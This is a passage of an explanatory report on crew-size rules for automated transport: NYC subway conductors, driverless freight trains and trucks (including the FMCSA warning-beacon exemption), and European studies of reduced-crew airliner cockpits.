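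In an earlier round of contract talks, the MTA asked to run trains without conductors and the union refused, according to TWU Local 100's *Leadership Discusses Record-High $870 Million Contract With Members Across the Transit System*. John Chiarello, the local's president, has said the contract bars the MTA from unilaterally expanding one-person operation.

The union also wanted the requirement in state law. In June 2025, with only two votes against, the legislature passed a bill requiring a conductor on every subway train more than two cars long. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December (FastDemocracy, *A 4873*, 2025). She said the bill would cost as much as $10 million a year and limit the benefit of investment in modern trains and signals (Progressive Railroading, *Hochul vetoes two-person crew mandate for NYC subway trains*, 2025). She also wrote in her veto message that one-person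 operation is safe (Streetsblog, *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains*).

Both chambers passed a new version in June 2026, *An Act to amend the public authorities law* (New York State Senate, 2026). It requires a conductor on every passenger train except where one-person operation is "currently permissible and in effect". The MTA would therefore not have to put conductors back on trains that already run without them, which resolves most of Hochul's objection about immediate cost. The objection about new signals remains, because the MTA could not extend one-person operation to another line without a change in the law.

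In August 2026, the state Senate's page for the bill (*Senate Bill S9586A*) still listed it as passed by both chambers, with no signature or veto. Hochul's first confirmed veto of any bill that year came on 20 November, according to *Full list* (Clark, 2026).

The bill's stated reasons mostly concern emergencies rather than driving or doors. It describes conductors as first responders who could save lives in a tunnel emergency or a terrorist attack. It refers to the "recent conviction" of a man who pleaded guilty in 2010 to plotting to bomb the subway, and versions of the bill date from the 2009–2010 session. It also gives an average rush-hour load of more than 10,000 passengers per train, several times what a subway train can hold. A second trained person could still help evacuate a crowded train, but the bill offers no evidence on how often evacuations happen or how much difference the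 conductor makes.

Opponents point to practice elsewhere. Researchers at New York University compiled data on more than 400 transit lines worldwide and found that 6% had two operators on a train, while the rest had one or none (NYU Marron Institute, *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*). The Marron Institute's Transit Costs Project joined other groups in thanking Hochul for the 2025 veto. The 6% figure shows that two-person crews are unusual, but it doesn't show that New York could safely drop them everywhere, because other metros may have shorter trains, straighter platforms or better cameras for checking the doors.

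The opponents' other main argument is about money. *Memo of Opposition* (2026), by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany and its allies, warned that the bill could waste much of the value of new signals. The state and the MTA committed $5.0 billion to signals in the 2020–24 capital programme and $5.4 billion in the next one. Better signals also let trains run closer together and more reliably, so the investment would keep some of its value with conductors aboard.

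The contract was due to expire in May 2026. On 20 November, the local's executive committee rejected a proposed replacement, mainly because of tougher penalties for absenteeism, according to The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026). New York law generally keeps an expired public-sector contract's terms in force until the two sides agree on a new one, so the limit on one-person trains can last without a new contract or statute.

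### Which differences could justify a different rule

Most driverless metros run on closed track, where fences, platform doors and sensors replace much of a driver's lookout work. AutoHaul is often explained the same way, but its track is only partly closed, with a public level crossing about every 40 km. US freight lines have roughly one per mile. However, a loaded freight train can need a mile or more to stop, so its crew can rarely avoid a car that pulls onto a crossing ahead. Crossings matter more after an accident or breakdown, when someone has to help the injured or move a train that is blocking a road. That is a good reason to keep a trained person within quick reach, either on the train or in a vehicle nearby.

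Another difference is that Rio Tinto controls the mines, trains and track, so it could fit everything to one design. US railroads exchange cars, run on one another's lines and share some track with passenger trains, which makes automation harder and more expensive to introduce. These conditions explain why US railroads have no AutoHaul, but they are a weaker argument for requiring a crew, because they don't make a conductor more useful once a railroad has a working system.

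The cargo and the surroundings give the strongest grounds for a stricter US rule. A derailed AutoHaul train spills iron ore, usually far from any town, whereas the train that destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic carried crude oil. Because the Pilbara is remote, staff may take hours to reach a stopped train, but the delay mostly costs the company money. People could die if staff took that long to reach a train leaking chemicals in a town.

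Length and weight are less important differences between the two cases. The longest US trains are about twice as long as Rio Tinto's and so are harder to handle, but AutoHaul shows that computers can drive a very heavy train over long distances. Trains in both countries also break down between stations, and someone has to inspect and secure them. In the Pilbara, staff travel to the train. A US railroad could propose the same arrangement, with conductors in road vehicles each covering several trains, but AutoHaul provides little evidence on whether they would arrive soon enough in a populated area.

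These differences support a rule that varies with the route and the cargo. The Crew Size Rule varies only partly with them. A large railroad needs special approval to run a one-person train whether it carries coal across empty country or chlorine through a city, although the FRA can consider the location and the cargo when it decides.

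## Driverless trucks

Some of the self-driving trucks on Texas highways have no backup driver, Mogg (2026) reported in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*. They haul freight among ordinary traffic, whereas Rio Tinto's crewless trains run in a remote region on a line with a single owner. The trucks can run without a driver because of what they can do for themselves and how US road law treats a machine that its drafters did not have in mind.

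### How a truck drives itself and how it stops

A level 4 truck senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Its computers find the truck's position by comparing the readings with a stored map, predict what nearby vehicles will do, and choose a path and speed. They repeat this many times a second. A loaded truck can weigh 36 tonnes and takes much longer to stop than a car, so the sensors must detect hazards several hundred metres ahead.

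The computers also check the equipment. If a tyre bursts, a sensor fails or the weather falls outside the operational design domain, the truck has to reach a minimal risk condition, which on a highway usually means parking on the shoulder. Developers duplicate the brakes, steering, power supply and computers so that the truck can still do this after one failure. A stopped truck is still a hazard because other drivers may not notice it in time.

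If a truck's computers cannot tell which way the cones lead through roadworks, a remote assistant can confirm a route. The truck cannot depend on the assistant for anything urgent, because the data link may be slow or fail. An assistant can still cause a crash by, for example, confirming a path into a lane where people are working. Such mistakes become more likely if one assistant has to handle many trucks.

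No assistant can change a tyre from a control centre, or walk along the shoulder with a warning triangle.

### Routes and mileage

Aurora, which develops a driving system for trucks that other companies build, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. It had passed 100,000 driverless miles by early October and opened a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso later that month, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). Its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported that the total passed 250,000 miles in January 2026 and that the company was opening seven more routes. The total had reached 440,000 miles by June, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026).

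In July 2026 Aurora introduced a second generation of trucks, based on a model from the manufacturer International. Their hardware is cheaper and designed to last a million miles (Lockridge, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, 2026). Roush, the company that produces the trucks, aimed to reach a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). The freight carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines has agreed to buy 500.

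Other companies have done less on public highways. Kodiak started with trucks that carry sand for oil companies on private roads in West Texas. Bot Auto, a Houston start-up, made a run on public roads in Houston with nobody aboard in 2025. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Kodiak's founder was talking about prioritizing highway work, and that Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas.

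Aurora said that its system had caused no collisions in its first 100,000 driverless miles, a count that leaves out crashes Aurora blamed on someone else. Even 440,000 miles without a crash would be almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Large trucks in the United States are involved in slightly under two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so an average fleet with human drivers would have less than a 1% chance of one over that distance. Aurora would need well over 150 million miles without a fatal crash to show statistically that its trucks do better than average. Minor crashes are more common, so comparing them with human drivers' crashes could give an answer sooner, but only if the roads are similar and the crashes are reported in the same way.

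### The observer in Aurora's cab

"Driverless" in these figures means that no person drives the truck, though someone may still be in the cab. Within weeks of the 2025 launch, Aurora put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks and said they contained some prototype parts. The observer was not there to drive, and Aurora maintained that its system did not need one.

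The arrangement lasted into 2026. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) said that the coming International trucks would allow driverless operation "without a partner-requested observer". Most of the driverless miles up to then must therefore have had a person in the cab, much like Rio Tinto's early autonomous mileage. Those miles are good evidence of how the system drives, as long as the observer did not intervene, but weaker evidence of how well the company copes when a truck breaks down with nobody in it.

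No law required this observer. Unlike a regulator, PACCAR did not have to hold a hearing, publish evidence or apply an equal-safety test. It may have been protecting itself, since a crash could bring lawsuits and bad publicity for the truck maker as well as the software maker. But Aurora could avoid the requirement by buying trucks elsewhere. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* described Aurora's purchase of International trucks as a step towards running without anyone in the cab.

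### Why no federal rule requires a driver

Federal trucking rules assume a human driver but do not explicitly require every truck to have one. They limit working hours, require medical checks, drug tests and a commercial licence, and assign various tasks to "the driver".

In October 2018 the Department of Transportation took up this gap in a policy document, *Automated Vehicles 3.0*. The department said it would interpret and adapt the terms "driver" and "operator" to recognise that they may refer to an automated system as well as a human. On this reading, the limits on working hours protect against human fatigue and do not apply to software. The department presented this partly as work still to do, and said it would consult the public where the law required it.

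Federal rules for driverless trucks are unfinished. In December 2024 the FMCSA, the federal trucking regulator, was still preparing a proposed rule on how trucking companies may operate automated trucks. In September 2026 the Department of Transportation issued an automated-vehicle strategy with plans for driverless-truck regulations, interstate freight corridors and federal safety standards, according to *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026). In late October the government was still laying out the path from limited to broader use, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

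For now, then, state law decides whether a driverless truck may run.

Vehicle design rules have been a smaller obstacle, because an automated truck can keep its steering wheel and pedals and meet the ordinary standards. In October 2026 the NHTSA, which sets those standards, proposed to drop the requirement for manual controls that a driverless vehicle does not need and to allow blue-green lights to identify automated driving (Garner-Bunch, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, 2026). If a state or a business partner wanted an observer aboard a truck built without manual controls, the observer could not take over the driving.

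### The warning triangles

Federal rules require truck drivers to warn other traffic about a stopped truck, a job that proved hard to automate. When a truck stops on a road or its shoulder for any reason except ordinary traffic, the driver must switch on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, set out three reflective triangles or at least six flares at specified distances behind and in front of the truck. The positions change near a bend or the top of a hill, so that approaching drivers get a warning before they can see the truck.

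The rule is meant to make stopped trucks visible, but because only a person can carry a triangle down the road, it in effect required a human within ten minutes of every truck. Aurora at first met it by sending another truck. The company told Land Line, the magazine of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), that its vehicles were often about ten minutes apart and that some had people aboard who could reach a stopped truck and put out the triangles.

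This works on a busy route but scales badly. A vehicle travelling at 65 mph covers about 11 miles in ten minutes, so a company would need a person roughly every 22 miles. Between Fort Worth and El Paso, it would need nearly 30 people on duty at all times, however few trucks it ran. The PACCAR observer could also have placed triangles, so the rule would have constrained Aurora most once the cabs were empty. In a 2025 email urging an exemption, Ariel Wolf, a lawyer at Venable, argued that developers "cannot scale the service" without one.

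Aurora and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, asked for a five-year exemption in 2023. They wanted to replace the triangles with flashing amber beacons high on the cab, and asked that the exemption also cover other companies in a similar position. The FMCSA received 51 comments, of which 25 were in favour, 25 expressed concerns and one was neutral.

Supporters of the petition included truck makers, freight companies, a national police association and the Institute for Safer Trucking, which pointed to the danger for drivers who set out triangles beside moving traffic. Opponents included OOIDA, several transport unions and a coalition of truck-safety groups. They asked how anyone would see a cab light around a blind bend, or if the truck was on its side or had an electrical fault. The safety coalition also objected that automated trucks had no performance standards to meet. Because there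 was no licensing process in which to raise such points, the petition became the place to argue about driverless trucks in general, according to Understanding AI's *Driverless trucks are coming and unions aren’t happy about it*. Opponents asked regulators to make companies keep a human driver for longer while they gathered more safety data.

### Why the FMCSA refused

The companies relied on two studies from 2022. In Waymo's study, run by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, 48 people drove around a test track, half by day and half by night, and came upon a stopped truck in three places. Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used its sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles responded. It showed beacons for eight minutes and then triangles for eight, at four kinds of location, by day and by night.

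The FMCSA denied the request in December 2024, and its *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) criticized both studies. Overall, slightly more vehicles in Aurora's study responded to the beacons than to the triangles. But the beacons did worse in five of the eight combinations of location and light, and the comparison used only about an hour of beacon time. In daylight on Waymo's track, nine of 12 drivers noticed the truck with beacons just after a bend, while all 12 noticed the one with triangles.

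The agency called that last result significantly worse, which is too strong a claim for so few drivers. If both devices worked equally well, all three misses would fall on the beacon side by chance about one time in nine. But an equal-safety test requires the applicant to supply the proof, and a result this uncertain could not help Waymo and Aurora.

Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, which is a more serious flaw because drivers might have been reacting to the truck itself. This matters because the beacon sits on the cab, at the far end of the truck, while a triangle stands behind the trailer. An approaching driver may therefore see the trailer before the beacon's light.

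The companies replied that beacons come on at once, while triangles may take ten minutes to put out. That speed is a real advantage, but the companies had not demonstrated it. People had apparently switched on the lights in both studies, so neither study showed that an automated truck would switch them on correctly.

The FMCSA also objected that the request was too broad. The companies had asked, on behalf of firms they did not name, to use "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The agency said it rarely granted industry-wide exemptions but would consider a better-defined beacon for specified companies in particular places.

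### From lawsuit to exemption

Aurora sued the FMCSA and the Department of Transportation in January 2025, as CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks* reported. A new administration took office that month, and in April it announced a framework to speed up the deployment of automated vehicles. On 9 October Aurora announced that it had permission to use the warning beacons. In *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025), Aurora compared them to the lights on emergency and construction vehicles. The court case ended on 24 October, according to Land Line.

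The permission was a three-month waiver, which the FMCSA can grant without first asking for public comments. Its conditions addressed the complaint about vagueness. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) required the beacons to be amber, meet a set brightness, sit at least 100 inches above the ground and have more than one power source. They had to start within ten minutes of a stop and flash until the truck moved again. Companies had to report crashes within five days. They could not carry passengers or hazardous materials, and they had to operate mainly on interstate highways.

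Any company with level 4 trucks could use the waiver if it notified the agency and certified that it could comply, and Kodiak signed up. No state could enforce a conflicting law against a company using the waiver in interstate commerce. The FMCSA kept renewing the waiver, and the last renewal ran from 10 July to 9 October 2026.

Meanwhile Aurora applied again for a five-year exemption. A second notice, FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), reports that Aurora resubmitted the two 2022 studies and added its experience under the first waiver. During that waiver, 34 trucks travelled more than 500,000 miles with no beacon malfunctions and no collisions while stopped with the beacons on. Aurora's driverless total rose by only about 150,000 miles in those months, so trucks with a person supervising must have driven most of those miles.

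The beacons work only when the truck is parked, so mileage is the wrong measure for them. They flashed for nearly ten hours in total, which shows that they switch on reliably. It doesn't show that they prevent collisions, because human-driven trucks probably wouldn't be hit in ten hours on the shoulder either, with or without warning triangles.

Commenters were again divided. One, quoted by the trucking site CDLLife, warned that drivers might not recognise a stopped truck until they were dangerously close. The Texas Trucking Association wanted the FMCSA to grant the exemption, watch the results and consider beacons for all trucks. OOIDA argued that the evidence did not cover a wide enough range of weather, light, traffic and road conditions.

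The FMCSA granted the exemption, which runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031 (Cruz, 2026, *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*). It covers Aurora and any other company with equivalent trucks that notifies the agency and meets the conditions. The beacons must now start within five minutes, and companies must file annual reports. The ban on passengers and hazardous materials remains. Driverless-truck companies welcomed the decision, and OOIDA questioned its safety (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*).

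The agency had thus approved the kind of industry-wide exemption it had called unusual in 2024. Like the rail regulator on crew size, it reversed itself with little new evidence about the central safety question. The stricter specifications address the objections about vague equipment and monitoring, but neither they nor the waiver data show how well approaching drivers see a cab light around a bend. The FMCSA also stressed that beacons spare drivers from walking into traffic, but when a truck has nobody aboard, they spare only the person the company would otherwise have sent to place the triangles.

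### Texas and California

Texas law has expressly allowed vehicles to drive without a human on board since 2017, and it treats the owner of the automated system as the operator for the purposes of traffic law. Cities may not add their own restrictions. In 2025 the legislature required companies that run driverless vehicles commercially to get state authorisation. A company must state, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition, and must give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The state can suspend the authorisation if the company's vehicles endanger the public. These changes move Texas a little way from allowing driverless vehicles by default towards requiring approval first, but the state relies mostly on the company's own statements.

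California, by contrast, let companies test driverless cars but excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which ruled out heavy trucks. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, wanted a permanent safeguard in case the state lifted the exclusion. In 2023 the legislature passed a bill to require a trained human operator in every automated vehicle above that weight. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate these trucks. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

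The department then proposed rules to allow autonomous trucks, Heavy Duty Trucking reported in 2025. A company would need three permits in turn, for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. Each testing stage would require 500,000 miles for heavy trucks, ten times as many as for cars. All the driverless miles Aurora had covered by June 2026 would not be enough to complete one stage.

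Aurora and Kodiak received the first California permits to test automated trucks in August 2026. Days earlier the Teamsters had sued to have the rules repealed, as Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

California still has a human-presence rule, but only as a stage that a company can complete, whereas the vetoed bills would have kept the operator aboard however good the trucks' record became. The required mileage is better evidence about everyday driving and common crashes than about deaths, for which even 500,000 miles is a tiny sample.

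### What Congress may require

The BUILD America 250 Act, the stalled transport bill that would also write two-person train crews into law, has a detailed part on automated trucks. Cannon (2026), in *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*, set out the main provisions:

| Subject | What the bill would require |
|---|---|
| Person on board | A human operator in any automated truck or bus carrying minors, or hazardous materials in amounts that require warning placards |
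| Safety case | Evidence and argument from the manufacturer that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human-driven truck |
| Remote staff | A limit, which the Department of Transportation would set, on how many vehicles one remote assistant may handle |
| Legal duties | At levels 4 and 5, the manufacturer takes on the driver's duties for real-time driving while the system is on |
| Stopped vehicles | A visual or digital alert to nearby road users |
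| Crashes | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain other crashes |

The department could also require remote staff to hold commercial licence endorsements or complete special training. The bill would set aside $27.5 million in 2027, rising to $29.5 million by 2031, for grants to train drivers and mechanics to work with automated trucks. An 18-person committee, including members from labour organisations, industry and the police, would advise on inspections.

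For ordinary freight, the bill would replace the person in the cab with a safety case and limits on remote work. It would still require a person on board where duties other than driving matter most. Children on a school bus need an adult in an emergency, and someone has to guard certain dangerous cargoes and tell firefighters what is leaking. The arguments for keeping a conductor on a train are similar. Yet the bill would require two people on most large railroads' freight trains, including those that carry grain or coal, but no one on a truck carrying the same load.

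The limit on how many trucks each remote assistant can handle could matter more to companies than the rule on hazardous cargo. The bill leaves that number to the department. If the department allowed only a few trucks per assistant, much of the saving in wages would disappear. A high limit would cost companies little, but several of an assistant's trucks might need help at once, for example when a storm closes a highway.

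Aurora, Kodiak and the industry's trade association support the bill. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, told Cannon that it would replace "today's patchwork of state regulations with a single federal standard". Depending on how courts read the final text, the bill could override California's permit stages and any state law the Teamsters later win that requires a human operator.

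## Airliners and the second pilot

Unlike a driverless truck, an airliner cannot stop when its automatic systems fail, so the pilots have to take over. Even so, automation has removed the flight engineer from the cockpit, and manufacturers now want to leave one pilot alone at the controls for part of a long flight.

### What the automation does and what the pilots do

Before departure, the pilots enter the route, weight and fuel into the flight management computer. One of them taxis the aircraft and takes off by hand. Soon afterwards they usually switch on the autopilot, which flies the stored route by moving the control surfaces. The autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold the chosen speed. When a controller assigns a new height, a pilot dials it in and the autopilot flies the climb.

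An automatic landing system follows the runway's radio beams down to the ground and raises the nose just before touchdown. It works only in moderate winds. The pilots still choose the runway, lower the flaps and wheels, and abandon the approach if something goes wrong. Airlines use automatic landing mainly in fog, and pilots land most flights by hand.

The two pilots divide the work. The "pilot flying" controls the aircraft, directly or through the autopilot. The "pilot monitoring" talks to controllers, reads out checklists and watches for mistakes, such as a wrongly entered altitude. They make big decisions together, for example whether to divert to another airport.

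Pilots' hardest job may come when the automation disconnects. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, and the two co-pilots at the controls stalled the aircraft without recognising the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but even with three pilots in the cockpit, the crew did not work out the problem in time, and all 228 people aboard died.

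### The two-pilot rule and the autopilot exception

For US airlines, "the minimum pilot crew is two pilots" under section 121.385 of the Code of Federal Regulations. This rule covers both cargo and passenger airlines and has no exception for better automation. The same section forbids one person from filling two required crew positions at once.

Smaller commercial operators come under a different part of the Code. They normally need a second pilot to carry passengers under instrument flight rules, which apply in cloud and poor visibility. Section 135.105 lets an autopilot take that pilot's place on these conditions:

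- No other rule requires two pilots. This excludes aircraft with ten or more passenger seats, types that need two pilots to fly them, and certain approaches in very low visibility.
- The autopilot is approved, in working order, and able to "maintain flight and maneuver it about the three axes", meaning that it can pitch, roll and turn the aircraft.
- The operator shows the FAA that such flights "can be conducted safely and in compliance with this part".
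- The FAA authorises the arrangement in the operator's own operating permissions, with any limits it thinks necessary.
- On scheduled commuter flights, the pilot has at least 100 hours in command of that make and model.

The autopilot has to reduce the pilot's workload. It does not have to notice that the pilot has collapsed, or to land.

European rules are stricter about jets. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), commercial flights need two pilots at the controls if the aircraft is a turbojet or has more than nine passenger seats. Only small turboprops may fly with one pilot at night or on instruments. Some light jets, including the HondaJet, are certified in Europe to be flown by one pilot, but a European charter company must still use two.

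*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives passenger numbers as one of the main reasons for treating large aircraft differently. A large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many people as a small one. The report also cites US figures from the 1980s on pilots who became incapacitated in flight. Charter and similar operators had 32 cases, and 32 people died, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. These figures probably exaggerate how much a second pilot helps, because a lone pilot who faints briefly and recovers may never report it.

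### How the flight engineer left the cockpit

Early jet airliners carried a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel, electricity and cabin pressure from a separate panel. Until the mid-1960s the FAA required one on any airliner heavier than 80,000 pounds. It then began to judge each new type by the crew's workload, and approved the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest US pilots' union, still negotiated contracts at some airlines that required a third crew member on the 737.

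The dispute reached a crisis when manufacturers designed new, larger aircraft, including the Boeing 757 and 767, whose computers could do much of the engineer's work. ALPA argued that a third person was needed to look out for other aircraft in crowded skies, share the work near busy airports and deal with failures while the pilots flew. It threatened a nationwide stoppage. In March 1981 President Ronald Reagan appointed a three-member task force led by John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and ALPA agreed to accept its findings.

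The task force heard from unions, airlines and manufacturers and compared accident records. Jets with two pilots had been at least as safe as those with three crew members. In July 1981 the task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new aircraft and that safety did not justify adding a third. Boeing had been building its first 767s with an engineer's station, and it converted them for two pilots. The Australian airline Ansett kept the station on its 767s because of an agreement with its unions.

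The accident comparison was imperfect, since the two-pilot jets were different models and mostly flew shorter routes. But it drew on about 15 years of airline service, which was possible only because the FAA had allowed both kinds of crew. No such record exists for single-pilot airliners, because the two-pilot rule prevents airlines from flying them. Large US railroads have the same problem with one-person trains.

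Removing the second pilot also differs from removing the flight engineer because it leaves the remaining pilot without a colleague to catch mistakes or take over.

### What the European study examined

Manufacturers asked EASA about two ways of flying large airliners with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot would fly the whole trip. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether either could be as safe as current practice, and published the results in June 2025.

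The researchers consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer as well as associations of pilots, airlines and controllers. EASA decided they should not present the project at conferences because the subject was sensitive, according to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025).

Under the eMCO plan, the pilots would first brief each other on the weather, the state of the aircraft and possible diversion airports. One would then leave to rest for up to two and a half hours. The autopilot would have to be on, with no serious failures and no bad weather ahead. If any of this changed, the lone pilot would wake the other, who would need time to become fully alert and then another briefing.

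*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines how having only one pilot in the cockpit would change about two dozen situations, from routine radio calls to fuel leaks and hijackings. A recurring problem was that the lone pilot would have to diagnose a fault, choose a response and carry it out with nobody to check any of it. An aircraft system might do some of the checking, but the manufacturers had not supplied enough detail for the researchers to judge whether theirs would.

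Loss of cabin pressure is one of the hardest cases. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can think clearly for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. The researchers did not know whether this was possible.

### The A350 experiment

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests in September 2024 in which nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the simulator to "rest" and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone. When called, the captain returned within a few minutes but was not supposed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. This delay simulated sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

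In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill on the way from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew called four times with changing news, and Lisbon, the obvious diversion airport, closed because of wind. Four of the lone pilots called the captain back after the first or second message. The other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. One of these five had already turned towards Lisbon and noticed that it was closed only while briefing the captain.

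In the second scenario, a hydraulic system overheated on a flight from Munich to San Francisco, and a second one failed as the captain sat down again. The lone pilots rated the mental demand at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the sick-passenger scenario, but individual ratings ranged from 0 to 10. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot while dealing with the first failure and noticed because an alarm sounded.

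The 15-minute rule worked badly. Five of the nine captains broke it in the first scenario and six in the second, typically by making calculations or joining the discussion. In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to recover, and the crew later changed several of those choices. One first officer said that "waiting for 15 minutes is a long time," and the pilots who did wait used up time while the aircraft was damaged or a passenger was very sick.

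None of the crews flew the scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so the experiment cannot show how many of these errors a normal crew would have avoided. Three crews, for example, left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, which made nearby runways look too short, but they might have made the same mistake with both pilots present. The captains also had not been asleep before they were called back, which probably made their return easier. On the other hand, the scenarios were difficult by design, and every crew kept control of the aircraft and agreed on somewhere to land. Several pilots credited the A350's automation and thought older Airbus models would have been much harder to handle alone.

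### The A320 experiment

In the other experiment, the resting pilots really slept. For *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (2025), Rutten, Fischer and colleagues brought crews to an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany, at three in the morning. The crews had slept less than four hours on average. The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat, wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity.

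Three crews had their rest cut short after 67 minutes, when the destination airport closed. An engine caught fire three minutes later. Two other crews completed the planned two and a half hours of rest and had the same engine fire 40 minutes later, once the first officer was fully awake.

| | Rest cut short (3 crews) | Rest completed (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to press the fire button | 1.0 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
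| Average time to release the first extinguisher | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Average time to release the second extinguisher | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Average time to clear the fire warning | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The differences in the first three steps, which are the urgent ones, are too small to draw conclusions from with five crews. One slow crew accounts for much of the gap in the last row. But in one of the three crews whose rest was cut short, the first officer felt unfit to act, and the captain did both jobs.

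The pilots who stayed on duty were a greater worry. Four of the five reported high fatigue while alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One said a bored, exhausted captain might be more dangerous in an emergency than a colleague who had just woken up.

The results are weak evidence about how often any of this would happen. The researchers had hoped for ten crews, each flying both versions, but recruited only five in ten months. Participation was unpaid, and the subject was controversial among pilots. The experiment also lacked a comparison flight with two pilots awake throughout, so some of the fatigue may have come from the early start. The captains could not use coffee or food to stay alert, as they normally would. The first officers woke from light sleep in the morning, and waking from deep sleep at night would probably leave them groggier.

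### The hazards left open

A second pilot can usually see when a colleague is ill or confused, though not always at once. In an older simulator study that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a subtle incapacitation, averaging 90 seconds. No instrument yet detects the same range of symptoms as well as a second pilot does. Pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes on every flight, and eye-tracking cameras may struggle with sunglasses or changing light. Software could look for illogical commands, but a healthy pilot may give no commands for long stretches of cruise.

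A device that requires a regular response, like the alerter on a locomotive, would detect a pilot who has passed out but might miss one who is confused. The automation would then have to keep flying until the other pilot was ready. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they would notice a problem more slowly than a colleague in the next seat, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

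Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery poorly. A fixed waiting period after waking therefore makes sense in principle, but the A350 captains showed that pilots readily ignore one in an emergency.

Toilet breaks are a more ordinary problem. Healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between visits, and the plan would leave one pilot alone at the controls for up to two and a half hours. A pilot who could not wait would leave the controls to the other pilot, who might still be half asleep.

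The researchers found no adequate substitute for cross-checking by a second pilot. Computers can check predictable steps but not every decision, and people who check their own work tend to repeat their mistakes.

These problems are worse with a single pilot for the whole flight. Rutten and colleagues conclude that an aircraft would have to detect the pilot's collapse, almost instantly when near the ground, then choose an airport and land by itself. An airliner safe enough for one pilot would therefore have to be able to fly without one, and the pilot would be there mostly to make decisions in unforeseen situations. A pilot on the ground could help, but only over a secure and reliable data link. If each flight had its own full-time ground pilot, the airline would not save on pilot wages.

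### Why equal safety could not be shown

EASA concluded that, "with the current cockpit design taken as a reference", equal safety between eMCO and a two-pilot crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The study had too few crews to estimate accident rates, so it could not measure how much more dangerous eMCO is, if at all. The researchers also could not assess the new equipment that the manufacturers had in mind. As with Aurora's warning beacons in 2024, the missing evidence still counted against the proposal.

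In January 2025, five months before it published the study, EASA had already moved its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). It now plans to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots for drowsiness or incapacitation, and to introduce it first on flights that still have two pilots. Any later proposal would have to draw on experience from those flights.

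This order makes sense for equipment that detects incapacitation or checks a pilot's entries, because two-pilot flights can show how often it misses a problem or raises a false alarm. Those flights will show less about how a pilot copes with hours alone. Rio Tinto's early autonomous trains left a similar gap in the evidence because they ran with a driver on board.

### The case for fewer pilots and the unions' reply

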